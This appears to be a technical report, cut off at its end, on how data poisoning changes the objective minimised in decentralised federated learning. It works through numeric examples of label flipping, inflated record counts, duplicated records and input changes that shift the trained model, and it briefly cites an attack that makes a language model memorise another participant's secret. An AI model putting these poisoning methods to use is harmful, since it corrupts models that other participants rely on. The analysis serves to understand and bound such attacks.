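# How Data Poisoning Changes the Objective Minimised in Decentralised Federated Learning

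## Local losses, global risk and learning without a server

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to share. Each party trains the model on its own data and sends out only the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Decentralised federated learning has no central server to collect these parameters, so each party exchanges them with a few neighbours. Over many rounds, the parties' copies of the model become more alike.

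Data poisoning is the corruption of training data at some of the parties. Training means searching for the parameters that minimise a function defined by the data. False records at one hospital or on one phone therefore spoil that participant's own model and also alter the function that everyone else is helping to minimise.

### From a server to a graph of neighbours

Brendan McMahan and colleagues coined the term "federated learning" in 2016, with phones in mind, and by 2019 Google was using the method for its Gboard keyboard. The standard definition, from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), includes a central server that coordinates the work. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes the usual procedure, federated averaging. The server picks some participants at random and sends them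 the current parameters. Each participant takes several steps of gradient descent on its own data, nudging the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss fastest, and returns the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more data, and begins the next round.

A server is a single point of failure, and with very many participants it can become a bottleneck. Sometimes there is also no organisation that all the participants would trust with the job. Without it, what remains is a graph. The participants are its nodes, and an edge joins two nodes that can talk to each other. Each node keeps its own copy of the model, x_i for node i, and a round goes like this:

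1. Node i takes a gradient step on its own data: y_i = x_i − γ∇f_i(x_i). Here f_i measures how badly the model fits node i's data, ∇f_i is its gradient (the direction and steepness of its rise) and γ is the step size.
2. Node i sends y_i to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. Node i replaces x_i with a weighted average of its own y_i and the ones it received.

Each node has its own model, so there is never a single current model, though averaging pulls the models towards one another. The averaging weights, which together form the mixing matrix, also affect how much each node's data ultimately count. For now, we assume every node counts equally.

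The term "decentralised federated learning" contradicts the definition of federated learning by Avent and colleagues, who call this setting fully decentralised or peer-to-peer learning. The term is still used, and there is a good argument for it. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) treats the server as a special case, equivalent to a graph in which all participants are neighbours. A poisoned update that gets past a server reaches the whole network in one round, whereas on a sparse graph it has to spread from neighbour to neighbour over several rounds.

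Training records can leak even when they stay on their owner's device. Bourgerie and colleagues list attacks that rebuild training images pixel by pixel from shared gradients. Yet honest neighbours cannot check the records, because they see only parameters. It is also not obvious who would investigate a problem. Avent and colleagues note that even when no server runs the training, someone must still choose the model and the algorithm and take responsibility for debugging.

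### The loss on one example, at one node and across the network

Everything starts from the loss on a single example, written ℓ(x; z), where x stands for the parameters and z for the example. For a spam filter, z is an email with its label, and the loss is large when the model gives that label a low probability. If node i holds m examples, its local loss is their average:

f_i(x) = (1/m) · [ℓ(x; z_i1) + … + ℓ(x; z_im)]

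All nodes use the same loss function ℓ, so their local losses differ only because their data differ. An attacker who can edit a node's data can therefore change its local loss without access to the software.

The global risk is the average of the local losses over all n nodes:

F(x) = (1/n) · [f_1(x) + … + f_n(x)]

More generally, the global objective is the weighted sum of local losses that the network as a whole minimises. With equal weights, it is F. Some papers, such as *Decentralized Optimization Resilient Against Local Data Poisoning Attacks* (Mao, Data and colleagues, 2024), use the plain sum instead, which has the same minimiser (the point x at which the function is lowest).

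Giving every node equal weight in F is a choice, and it makes each record at a small node count for more. If a clinic holds 100 records and a hospital 10,000, each clinic record carries a hundred times the weight of a hospital record, and someone who corrupts the whole clinic gains as large a share of the objective as someone who corrupts the whole hospital. Federated averaging with a server usually weights nodes by their number of records instead. In most of the theory, every node has the same number of records, so the two averages are equal.

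In a simple example, the model has a single parameter x, each record is a number z, and the loss is ½(x − z)². A node that holds 8, 10 and 12 has the local loss ½(x − 10)² + 4/3. The constant does not affect where the minimum lies, so dropping it leaves node i with the local loss ½(x − a_i)², where the target a_i is the mean of the node's records.

Now take five nodes with the targets 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. If each node trained alone, three would converge to 0 and two to 10. The gradient of the global risk is x − 4, so the global risk is lowest at x = 4, which doesn't minimise any node's local loss. The global risk at that point is 12, not zero, because no single x matches every target.

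### The data held and the distribution behind them

A node's local loss is computed from the records it holds, but its owner cares about the loss on future cases. Node i's records are drawn from a distribution D_i. The expected loss under D_i is the node's population loss, and the average of these losses over all nodes is the population risk, R(x). The global risk F, computed from actual records, is the empirical risk. In the five-node network, if the quantity that node 4 measures has a true mean of 9 but a sample mean of 10, the population risk is minimised at 3.8 rather than 4.

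Training can only work on F, and success on F carries over to R imperfectly. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, split the shortfall into parts. Write x̂ for the model that training produces, x_R for the minimiser of R and x_F for the minimiser of F. Then, in expectation,

R(x̂) − R(x_R) = [R(x̂) − F(x̂)] + [F(x̂) − F(x_F)] + [F(x_F) − R(x_R)]

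The first bracket is the generalisation error, the difference in loss between unseen records and training records. The second is the optimisation error, which measures how far training stopped short of the best fit to the training records. The third is never positive on average, because x_F fits the training records at least as well as x_R, and the expected loss of x_R on a random sample is R(x_R).

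Poisoning changes F but not R. An attacker can relabel a hospital's scans, but this does not change which patients come in next month. So the network may have no optimisation error on the records it holds and still do badly on real cases. More data may not fix this. Ye and colleagues found that the damage to generalisation from Byzantine nodes, which may send any message, depends on how much the honest nodes' data differ and not on how many examples each one holds.

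Papers define f_i differently. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) defines it as an expectation over the node's distribution, while Mao and colleagues define it as an average over the records in the node's data set. The average is the natural definition for poisoning, because the attacker edits the records.

### How far honest nodes differ

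Nodes rarely hold similar data. In an example from Bourgerie and colleagues, a hospital in a polluted area records more respiratory disease than one in clean air. Two hospitals may also apply different standards when they diagnose hypertension from the same blood pressure. This second difference is difficult for any defence, because an attacker who relabels borderline patients could produce exactly the same records as an honest hospital with an unusual threshold.

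Experimenters often create heterogeneity by dividing an existing data set among nodes by label. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) use the extreme case, splitting MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, among ten nodes so that each holds only one digit.

To put a number on heterogeneity, theorists compare gradients. If two nodes stand at the same parameters x and compute their gradients, the distance between the results shows how strongly their data disagree about where to go next. Two bounds matter here, and both have to hold at every x in the region where training takes place:

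- ξ bounds the distance between any honest node's gradient and the mean of the honest gradients: ‖∇f_i(x) − mean‖ ≤ ξ.
- κ bounds the distance between the gradients of any two nodes: ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖ ≤ κ.

Peng and colleagues use ξ, and Mao and colleagues use κ. If both cover the same nodes and are as tight as possible, κ is at least ξ and at most 2ξ, so they differ by at most a factor of two. In the five-node network, the gradient at node i is x − a_i. The x cancels in every comparison, so κ = 10 and, with all five nodes honest, ξ = 6.

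He and colleagues use a milder measure, ζ², which bounds the mean squared distance rather than the largest distance. In a network with 99 targets at 0 and one at 10, ξ is 9.9 while ζ is about 1. A guarantee in terms of ζ can therefore look reassuring even when one honest node is an outlier that a defence tends to discard.

The ξ of Peng and colleagues also covers only honest nodes, while the κ of Mao and colleagues covers every node, including those the attacker later poisons, with their losses measured before the attack. Mao and colleagues therefore assume that the data lost to poisoning were not too different from the data that remain.

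### Three objectives to keep apart

Mao and colleagues model data poisoning as replacing the local loss f_j of each attacked node with another function f̃_j before training starts. The attacker may know the graph, the algorithm and every other node's loss, but cannot change f̃_j during training. The attacked node still follows the protocol and computes the gradients of f̃_j correctly. If the attacker changes only the labels, the attack is called label poisoning, and f̃_j keeps the same form as an honest loss.

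Under this kind of attack, "the objective" could mean any of three functions. Let H be the set of honest nodes and P the set of poisoned nodes, with n nodes in total.

| Objective | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean | the sum of f_i over H plus the sum of the original f_j over P, divided by n |
| Honest | the sum of f_i over H, divided by the number of honest nodes |
| Poisoned | the sum of f_i over H plus the sum of the replaced f̃_j over P, divided by n |

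The data now in the network define the poisoned objective, though nobody aims to minimise it. Researchers judge success by one of the other two objectives.

Mao and colleagues measure error against the clean minimiser, the model that the network would have found had nobody attacked it. Most work on Byzantine nodes measures error against the honest objective instead. He and colleagues average over the regular nodes only, and Ye and colleagues explicitly exclude Byzantine nodes from both their empirical and their population risk. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) also uses the honest objective, for networks with a server, whether the misbehaving participants are Byzantine or only hold poisoned data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses it for networks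 with a server too, and the same group kept it when they moved to networks without one.

The honest objective is almost unavoidable for Byzantine nodes, because a node that can send anything may never have had genuine data, in which case there is no original f_j to restore. With data poisoning, genuine records often did exist. If someone tampers with a hospital's files, its patients still deserve a model that works for them, and the clean objective includes them while the honest objective drops them. An account that a spammer opened to submit false labels should be dropped.

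Gabrielli and Tolomei mix the two standards. They state the problem as minimising the honest objective, the average loss of the honest nodes. But they measure damage by comparing each honest node's model with the one it would have reached in a run with no Byzantine nodes. The compromised nodes take part in that run as honest ones, so it trains on the clean objective.

How much the choice matters depends on heterogeneity. Let δ be the global contamination rate, the fraction of nodes that are poisoned. The clean objective is then (1 − δ) times the honest objective plus δ times the average of the original losses at the poisoned nodes. Take gradients and subtract:

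clean gradient − honest gradient = δ · (mean original gradient over P − mean gradient over H)

The bracketed term has norm at most κ, so the two gradients differ by at most δκ. The choice of standard makes no difference when all nodes have the same local loss, since κ is then zero, and little difference when few nodes are poisoned.

In the five-node network, the clean and honest objectives have quite different minimisers. Node 5 is poisoned, and its original target was 10, so the clean minimiser is still 4. The four honest nodes have targets 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the honest minimiser is 2.5. With δ = 1/5 and κ = 10, the gradients of the two objectives could differ by up to 2, and they actually differ by 1.5. Losing node 5 also raises ξ from 6 to 7.5, because node 4 is now the only node with a target of 10 and is further from the mean of the honest nodes. A defence that detected and fully excluded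 node 5 would bring the network to 2.5. Its error would be zero against the honest objective but 1.5 against the clean objective, even though the attacker's false data had no effect on the result.

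## How the algorithm sets each node's weight in the objective

The global risk F gives every local loss the weight 1/n, but a decentralised network has no server to enforce this. The weights instead depend on how the nodes average one another's models and how much each node trains between averaging steps, so two networks with identical data can minimise different functions.

### Rows and columns of the mixing matrix

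The three-step round described above is known as decentralised gradient descent. In its last step, node i averages its own y_i = x_i − γ∇f_i(x_i) with those of its neighbours:

x_i(new) = w_i1·y_1 + w_i2·y_2 + … + w_in·y_n

Here w_ij is the weight that node i gives to node j's model. It is zero unless the two nodes are neighbours or i = j. These weights form the mixing matrix W, where row i contains the weights that node i gives and column j contains the weights given to node j's model. Each row sums to one because each node computes a weighted average, but the columns don't have to sum to one.

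The column sums decide how much each node counts. Take the mean x̄ of all n new models. Each y_j enters it once for every node that uses it, so its total weight is the sum of column j, divided by n. If every column sums to one, W is doubly stochastic, and the mean of the new models is just the mean of the y_j:

x̄(new) = x̄ − γ · (1/n) · [∇f_1(x_1) + … + ∇f_n(x_n)]

Averaging leaves the mean of the models unchanged, and each node's gradient moves it with weight 1/n. As long as the models stay close together, the right-hand side is nearly a gradient step on F. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, restate the classical guarantee that every node converges to the same minimiser of F if the losses are convex with bounded slopes, the network stays connected, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. They average before taking the gradient step,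 but each gradient's weight is still 1/n.

Now suppose that only the rows sum to one. This is the easier matrix to build, since each node can fix its own row without consulting anyone. Let q_1, …, q_n be positive numbers that sum to one and satisfy, for every j,

q_1·w_1j + q_2·w_2j + … + q_n·w_nj = q_j

In the language of linear algebra, q is the left eigenvector of W for the eigenvalue 1. A connected network in which every node keeps some weight on its own model has exactly one such q. Replace the plain mean with the weighted mean z = q_1·x_1 + … + q_n·x_n, and the same calculation gives

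z(new) = z − γ · [q_1·∇f_1(x_1) + … + q_n·∇f_n(x_n)]

So the nodes descend on Σ q_i f_i(x), where q_i is node i's effective weight. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the nodes converge to the minimiser of this sum under similar conditions. A doubly stochastic matrix is the special case in which every q_i equals 1/n.

### The star network

In a star network of the five nodes with targets 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, node 5 is the hub, and nodes 1 to 4 are leaves that exchange models only with the hub. If each node gives equal weight to all the models it has, including its own, the hub averages five models with weight 1/5 each, and a leaf averages two with weight 1/2 each. This weighting is common, and *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (2025) gives it as a straightforward way to make the rows sum to one.

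The columns do not sum to one. The hub's column adds up to 4 × 1/2 + 1/5 = 2.2 and each leaf's to 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7. For a leaf, the equation for q reads

q_leaf = (1/2)·q_leaf + (1/5)·q_hub

and so q_leaf = (2/5)·q_hub. Since the five weights sum to one, the hub has 5/13 and each leaf 2/13.

With squared losses, the minimiser of the weighted objective is the weighted mean of the targets, (2/13) × 10 + (5/13) × 10 = 70/13, or about 5.4. The minimiser of F was 4. Nobody has touched the data, and the model has still moved by 1.4, because one of the two nodes with a target of 10 sits in the middle. With node 1 as the hub, the result would be 40/13, or about 3.1. (Squared losses don't have bounded slopes, so the general theorem does not strictly apply. Here the weighted gradient is exactly z − 70/13, and each round shrinks the distance from z to 70/13 by the factor 1 − γ.)

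A node's effective weight is also the fraction of a change to its model that every node ends up with if training stops and averaging continues. If we add 1 to the hub's model, the hub retains 0.2 of the change after one round and each leaf has 0.5. The hub then has 0.44 and each leaf 0.35 after two rounds, and 0.37 and 0.40 after three. All five nodes converge to 5/13, or about 0.385. The same change at a leaf converges to 2/13 at every node. Poisoned data at the hub therefore carry 2.5 times the weight in the common model that they would at a leaf.

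The Metropolis rule restores equal weights in the objective. Both ends of a link use the same weight, which depends on how many neighbours the better-connected end has. On the star, each link can get 1/5, so the hub still averages all five models equally while each leaf keeps 4/5 of its own. All columns now sum to one, and the minimiser is 4 again. Averaging is slower, though, because differences between leaves shrink by only a fifth in each round instead of halving.

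Some networks limit which weights the algorithm can use. On a graph with one-way links, doubly stochastic weights may not be feasible. *A Joint Power-Privacy Control Framework for Decentralized Learning* (Ziaeddini, Yakimenka and Kliewer, 2026) studies radio networks in which neighbours transmit at the same time and each device receives the sum of its neighbours' signals. Transmit power and channel quality then determine the weights, so a device with a strong signal gets more weight unless the algorithm corrects for it.

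The weights may also change over time. Sundaram and Gharesifard point out that if a network uses one matrix for a long time and then another with a different q, the nodes can oscillate between two minimisers. If a star alternated between node 5 and node 1 as its hub, its nodes would drift back and forth between 5.4 and 3.1, and the network would minimise no single objective. Robust aggregation rules have the same problem because they may discard different messages in each round.

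### A fixed step size leaves the nodes in partial disagreement

The analysis so far assumes that the models stay close together, which a shrinking step size ensures. A fixed step size gets near the answer much faster than a shrinking one, but stops short of it. Suppose all five nodes' models equal 4. The gradient is 4 at node 1 and −6 at node 4, so their next steps move their models apart, and averaging with a few neighbours only partly reverses this.

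Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, identified what the network minimises in this case. If W is symmetric and doubly stochastic and the nodes average before they step, fixed-step training is ordinary gradient descent on a function with a separate variable for each node. Up to a constant factor, it is

f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n) + (1/2γ) · Σ w_ij·‖x_i − x_j‖²

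where the last sum counts each pair of neighbours once. The first part lets each node fit its own data, and the second penalises disagreement. A smaller step makes the penalty heavier, but no fixed step makes it absolute.

In this report, each node takes a gradient step and then averages. On the star with Metropolis weights and γ = 0.1, nodes 1 to 3 settle at 3.29, node 4 at 6.14 and the hub at 4. With γ = 0.01, the leaves settle much closer to 4, with nodes 1 to 3 at 3.90 and node 4 at 4.29. The network's mean is exactly 4 in both cases, but only because all five losses have the same curvature. *Beyond Gaussian Calibration* (2026) gives the general formula for this case. When curvatures differ, the mean generally differs from the minimiser too.

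In *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD*, Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut (2026) derive the error to first order for smooth, strongly convex losses. It is proportional to the step size, grows with heterogeneity and with the sparseness of the graph, and vanishes if every node averages all the models equally. They also propose a simple correction that extrapolates from runs with different step sizes. In the star, doubling the result for γ = 0.01 and subtracting the result for γ = 0.02 moves node 4 from 4.29 to 4.02.

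Smaller steps remove this error. They would not remove the error in the star with unequal weights, because the minimiser there is 5.4 instead of 4 whatever the step size.

### Nodes that train more count for more

To reduce communication, nodes often take several gradient steps between exchanges. A node that takes K_i small steps moves about K_i times as far along its own gradient, so its effective weight is proportional to q_i·K_i. In the star with Metropolis weights, if the hub takes four steps per round and each leaf takes one, the hub's share rises from 1/5 to 1/2 and the minimiser moves from 4 to 6.25.

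*Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) analysed this effect for training with a server, where earlier theory had mostly assumed that all participants take the same number of steps. Real systems often have each participant pass through its own data a fixed number of times, so those with more data take more steps. If the server also weights participants by their number of records, that number is counted twice, and *FedShuffle* (2022) shows that a participant's effective weight is then proportional to the square of its number of records. A hospital with 10,000 records would have 10,000 times the weight of a clinic with 100, instead of the 100 times that sample-count weighting intends.

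The usual way to correct for participants taking different numbers of local steps is to divide each participant's update by its number of steps before averaging, as *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) describes. Without a server, a node can apply the same correction to its own update, but its neighbours cannot check the division.

Dividing by the number of steps can still leave a bias, because over many local steps a node moves toward the minimum of its own loss and away from the shared model. In the extreme case, each node reaches its own minimum, and the network's average of these local minimisers equals the minimiser of F only in special cases, such as when the losses have equal curvature. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Federated Averaging via Random Walk*, avoid long stays at one node by sending the model on a random walk and updating it at each stop. The route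 again sets the weights, because a walker that picks its next neighbour at random visits nodes in proportion to their number of neighbours, as *The Entrapment Problem in Random Walk Decentralized Learning* (2024) notes. On a star network, the walker is at the hub every second step, so the hub gets half the total weight.

Timing has a similar effect in asynchronous training, where nodes do not wait for one another and faster ones complete more updates. *Asynchronous Decentralized Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which each worker repeatedly takes a gradient step and then averages its model with that of one random neighbour. Although the averaging is doubly stochastic, the method minimises Σ p_i f_i, where p_i is worker i's share of all updates. The paper's two remedies, meant for a computing cluster, are to let every worker use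 all the data or to give faster workers more of it. Federated nodes can do neither because their data are private and stay where they are, so a hospital with newer computers gets more weight in the objective.

### What gradient tracking and push-sum correct

Gradient tracking removes the error that comes from a fixed step size. Xin, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for decentralized optimization with first-order methods*, trace that error to a simple fact: at the minimiser of F, the individual gradients are not zero, although their mean is. A node that follows its own gradient will therefore always step away from the right answer. With gradient tracking, each node follows a running estimate g_i of the network's mean gradient instead. The estimate starts at the node's own gradient, and in each round the node updates it as

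g_i(new) = Σ_j w_ij·g_j + ∇f_i(x_i(new)) − ∇f_i(x_i)

Each node averages its neighbours' estimates of the mean gradient and adds the change in its own gradient. If W is doubly stochastic, the mean of the estimates always equals the mean of the gradients. Once the nodes agree on the minimiser, all the estimates can be zero, and the nodes stop updating their models. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the nodes reach the exact minimiser with a fixed step size.

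Gradient tracking by itself does not make the weights equal. If the same rows-only matrix averages both the models and the estimates, the q-weighted mean of the estimates follows the q-weighted mean gradient, and the star converges exactly to 70/13. Because gradient tracking does not filter data, it brings the network to the exact minimiser of the weighted objective even when the records behind that objective are false.

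Push-sum corrects for unequal weights. Each node divides its model into shares that sum to one, so the columns of the matrix sum to one and the network's total stays constant. The hub of the star divides its model into five equal shares and keeps one, and each leaf divides its model into two and keeps one. But the rows no longer sum to one, and without training the hub would end up with 25/13 of the true average and each leaf with 10/13. To correct this, every node also holds a counter that starts at 1, and the nodes divide and add up the counters in the same way as the models. The hub's counter approaches 25/13 and each leaf's approaches 10/13, so each node recovers the average by dividing its model by its counter. Gradient-Push, as Xin and colleagues describe it, adds gradient steps to push-sum and computes each gradient at the corrected model. Each node must know how many others receive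 its messages.

Nodes can also get equal weights by keeping the rows-only matrix and dividing each gradient by q_i, so that the hub of the star multiplies its gradient by 13/5 and each leaf by 13/2. Ziaeddini and colleagues use this correction in their radio networks. The nodes must estimate q as the algorithm runs, and in the method that Xin and colleagues describe, every node needs a unique identifier to do so. Xin and colleagues prefer Push-Pull, which averages the models with a rows-only matrix and the gradient estimates with a columns-only one. It reaches the minimiser of F with a fixed step and without a doubly stochastic matrix.

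None of these methods automatically compensates for nodes that update more often. *Advances in Asynchronous Parallel and Distributed Optimization* (2020) notes that an asynchronous version of Gradient-Push copes with delays but still gives more weight to the losses of the workers that update most often. Bai, Dong and Qin (2026), in *On the Push-Based Asynchronous Federated Learning*, combine push-sum with a buffer that keeps only the latest message from each sender. This stops a fast node from filling its neighbours' averages with repeated messages, but the node still takes more gradient steps than a slow one. Compensation has to act on the steps themselves. *Rescaled Asynchronous SGD* (2026) does this by giving slower workers proportionally larger steps, and proves convergence for whatever weights the designer intended.

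van Elst, Fercoq and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Efficient Asynchronous Gossip Algorithm*, get equal weights in another way. Two neighbours wake at random, improve their models and average them, and each also stores a correction term. In each meeting, one node's term rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, so the terms always sum to zero across the network. At rest, each term equals the gradient of that node's own loss (or a subgradient, where the loss has a kink). The gradients therefore sum to zero too, which is the condition for the minimiser of the unweighted sum, no matter how often each node woke up. Asynchrony makes unequal weights likely, but it does not force them on the designer.

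### Weights chosen on purpose

Designers sometimes want unequal weights, most often because nodes hold different amounts of data. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to build chosen weights into the training. Each node can multiply its loss by its weight and average with a doubly stochastic matrix, or the nodes can leave their losses unchanged and average with a rows-only matrix whose q equals the desired weights. Both methods lead to the same objective, but the second can converge faster, especially if nodes with large weights also have many neighbours.

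Suppose that each leaf of the star holds 200 records and the hub holds 500. Liu and colleagues' matrix recipe has one free parameter, the share of its own model that a node always keeps. Setting it to 1/5 gives the matrix we began with, which has weights of 1/5 at the hub and 1/2 at the leaves. Whether a mixing matrix is biased depends on the intended objective, so the result of 70/13, which was an error when every node was supposed to count equally, is correct here if each node should count in proportion to its records.

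Sample-count weighting relies on each node's count of its own records, which only that node can verify. In the recipe of Liu and colleagues, each node tells its neighbours its weight and its number of neighbours. If node 4 claims 2,000 records instead of 200, its effective weight rises from 2/13 to 20/31, or from 15% to 65%, and the minimiser moves to about 8.1. The false claim leaves the hub's row unchanged and alters only node 4's own row, where the weight on the hub's model falls from 1/2 to 1/20. A node could gain the same influence without a false report by ignoring the protocol and giving its neighbours' models too little weight.

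When weights depend on record counts, an attacker who can edit a node's data can raise its weight without misreporting the count. Replacing each record with ten copies leaves the node's average loss unchanged but increases its record count, and therefore its weight, tenfold. Under equal weighting, the copies have no effect, provided that every node takes the same number of steps.

Equal weighting is the hardest of these schemes to exploit, because a node cannot raise its weight by inflating a count or changing its data. Under the Metropolis rule, a node that overstates its number of neighbours only slows the averaging, because both ends of each of its links then use the same smaller weight. However, someone who enrols five nodes still gets five shares. Designers can also let the receiving node set the weights. Taherpour and Wang (2026), in *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip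 and Virtual Voting*, allow each node to weight incoming models by trust, freshness or a validation score, although their experiments use equal weights.

Worst-case weighting is meant to be fairer: it minimises the largest local loss, max f_i(x), so that no participant ends up with a model much worse than everyone else's. At each x, the node with the highest loss gets all the weight. In the five-node network, this moves the minimiser from 4 to 5, halfway between the two groups' targets. At 4, the nodes with a target of 0 have a loss of 8 and the others have a loss of 18, whereas at 5 every node has a loss of 12.5.

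Bad data can raise a node's weight under this scheme even if the node reports everything truthfully. Suppose node 5 holds two records, −20 and 40. Their mean is still 10, so its local loss is ½(x − 10)² + 450, where the constant comes from the spread of the records. Under equal weights, the constant doesn't affect the minimiser, which stays at 4. Under worst-case weighting, node 5 now has the highest loss at every x near the targets, so the other four nodes get zero weight and the network converges to 10. Noisy instruments at an honest node would have the same effect as an attacker scrambling the node's records.

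## How poisoned data alter a local loss and move the minimum

Under equal weighting, false records cannot raise a node's weight, but they do change the shape of its local loss.

### The poisoned objective as a mixture

Write F_H for the honest objective, f̃_P for the average loss of the poisoned nodes on their corrupted data, and F̃ for the poisoned objective. With a fraction δ of the nodes poisoned,

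F̃(x) = (1 − δ)·F_H(x) + δ·f̃_P(x)

The attacker controls only the second term. Taking gradients and subtracting shows how far the poisoned objective departs from the honest one at any x:

∇F̃(x) − ∇F_H(x) = δ · [∇f̃_P(x) − ∇F_H(x)]

Peng and colleagues define A as the largest distance between any poisoned node's gradient and the mean honest gradient; ξ is the corresponding measure for honest nodes. The right-hand side then has length at most δA.

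To turn this into a distance between minimisers, suppose that F_H is μ-strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (μ/2)‖x‖². The gradients of such a function at any two points differ by at least μ times the distance between the points, as Zhou (2018) shows in *On the Fenchel Duality between Strong Convexity and Lipschitz Continuous Gradient*. Let x_H be the minimiser of F_H and x̃ the minimiser of F̃.

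1. At x̃ the poisoned gradient is zero, so the honest gradient there has length at most δA.
2. At x_H the honest gradient is zero.
3. Between the two points the honest gradient therefore changes by at most δA, and by strong convexity it changes by at least μ‖x̃ − x_H‖.

It follows that

‖x̃ − x_H‖ ≤ δA/μ

The argument uses the poisoned nodes' gradients only at x̃ and doesn't require their losses to be convex. Another inequality in Zhou's paper bounds the harm to honest nodes, showing that the honest objective at x̃ exceeds its minimum by at most δ²A²/(2μ). Doubling the number of poisoned nodes doubles the bound on the distance and quadruples the bound on the excess loss.

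The same steps work with the clean objective as the standard, except that A becomes the amount by which the attack changed the poisoned nodes' own gradients.

### Node 5 with a target of −20

In the five-node network, suppose an attacker changes node 5's target from 10 to −20. The poisoned minimiser is the mean of the new targets, (0 + 0 + 0 + 10 − 20)/5 = −2, which is 4.5 below the honest minimiser of 2.5. The honest gradient is x − 2.5 and node 5's gradient is x + 20, so they differ by 22.5 at every x. Since μ = 1, the bound is 0.2 × 22.5 = 4.5, which equals the distance between the two minimisers. The honest objective rises from 9.375 to 19.5, which also matches its bound. The poisoned minimiser is 6 below the clean minimiser of 4, and this is one fifth of the 30 by which the target changed.

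The bound is exact here because there is only one poisoned node and all the losses have the same curvature. With several poisoned nodes it can be very loose. If nodes 4 and 5 had targets of −20 and 20, the bound would be 0.4 × 20 = 8, but their effects would cancel and the minimum would stay at 0, where the combined loss of the three honest nodes is lowest.

With unequal weights, the poisoned nodes' total effective weight replaces δ. In the star with equal weights in each row and node 5 as the hub, that weight is 5/13, and the minimiser is (2/13) × 10 + (5/13) × (−20) = −80/13, or about −6.2, compared with 5.4 before the attack. If node 1 were the hub and node 5 a leaf, the same false data would bring the minimiser to only −20/13, or about −1.5.

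A similar limit applies in federated averaging with a server. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) studies a malicious participant that reshapes its own loss so that a language model memorises another participant's secret. The server's averaging scales the strength of the attack by the attacker's share of all the data.

### Changed labels tilt the loss

The size of A depends on what the attacker can change. Softmax regression, a standard linear method for sorting inputs into K classes, shows the effect of labels most clearly. The model has a vector of parameters x_k for each class, and for an input u it gives class k the score x_k·u. The loss on an example with label b is

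log[exp(x_1·u) + … + exp(x_K·u)] − x_b·u

The label appears only in the last term. Changing it from b to c adds (x_b − x_c)·u to the loss. This addition is linear in the parameters, so it changes the gradient by the same vector at every x and leaves the second derivatives, and hence the curvature, unchanged. The gradient gains u in the block for class b and loses u in the block for class c, a change of length √2·‖u‖.

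Because a sum of linear terms is linear, the poisoned objective is the clean objective plus one linear function, however many labels the attacker edits and at however many nodes. The attacker chooses the direction and steepness of that function. Edits can also cancel each other. If a node relabels equal numbers of 3s as 6s and 6s as 3s, the remaining linear term depends on the difference between the average images of the two groups.

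Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) prove a general version for two classes and linear models in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*. With labels of +1 and −1, they split the average loss into a part that ignores the labels and a linear part that depends on them only through the average of label times input. The split works for the logistic and squared losses, among others, but not for the hinge loss used in support vector machines. Where it works, two sets of labels for the same inputs give the same loss function if this average is the same. If someone replaces a node's labels with coin flips, the linear part is zero on average. The rest of a logistic loss is lowest when every prediction is 50:50, so random labels pull the model towards such predictions.

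The tilt in softmax regression is bounded because there are only K labels to choose from. Take ten nodes whose email is 90% spam and a logistic model with a single parameter, the log-odds that an email is spam. If all ten nodes are honest, the loss is minimised at log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. If one node marks all its email as legitimate, the share of emails marked as spam falls to 81% and the minimum moves to about 1.45. No relabelling at that node could lower it further.

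Squared loss has no such limit. Expanding ½(x − z)² gives ½x² − zx + ½z². Apart from the constant ½z², the label z again appears only in a linear term, but here z can be any number. A target of −2,000 at node 5 would move the minimiser to −398. A range check in the training software would help, since a node with poisoned data still runs that software as intended. If the check accepted only values from 0 to 10, the lowest minimiser node 5 could produce would be 2.

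In their 2024 paper on networks with a server, Peng and colleagues prove that, for softmax regression with non-negative inputs such as pixel values, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input at any node. This bound holds whatever fraction of the labels the attacker changes. They also measured A during training. When each node held data for only one digit, A was close to ξ, so the poisoned node's gradient was about as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest gradient.

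A bounded tilt can still move the minimum a long way if the loss is nearly flat. In softmax regression, adding the same vector to every class's parameters doesn't change the predictions, so the loss has no curvature in that direction and μ is zero. Adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖x‖² to each local loss makes it strongly convex. But with δ = 0.1, inputs of length one and μ = 0.01, the bound on the distance from the clean minimiser is 14, which is too loose to be much help in locating the poisoned minimum.

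Peng and colleagues also test an attack that changes labels during training, always choosing the label to which the current model assigns the lowest probability. The poisoned node's objective stays fixed even though its labels change. The least probable label has the highest loss, so the node minimises the largest loss that any label would give. This function is convex and is lowest when all labels are equally probable.

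### Changed inputs alter the curvature as well

So far, every input in the five-node example has been 1. With a general input s, the model predicts s·x and the loss is ½(sx − z)². Its curvature is s², so an attacker who can change inputs can make a local loss steeper as well as tilt it.

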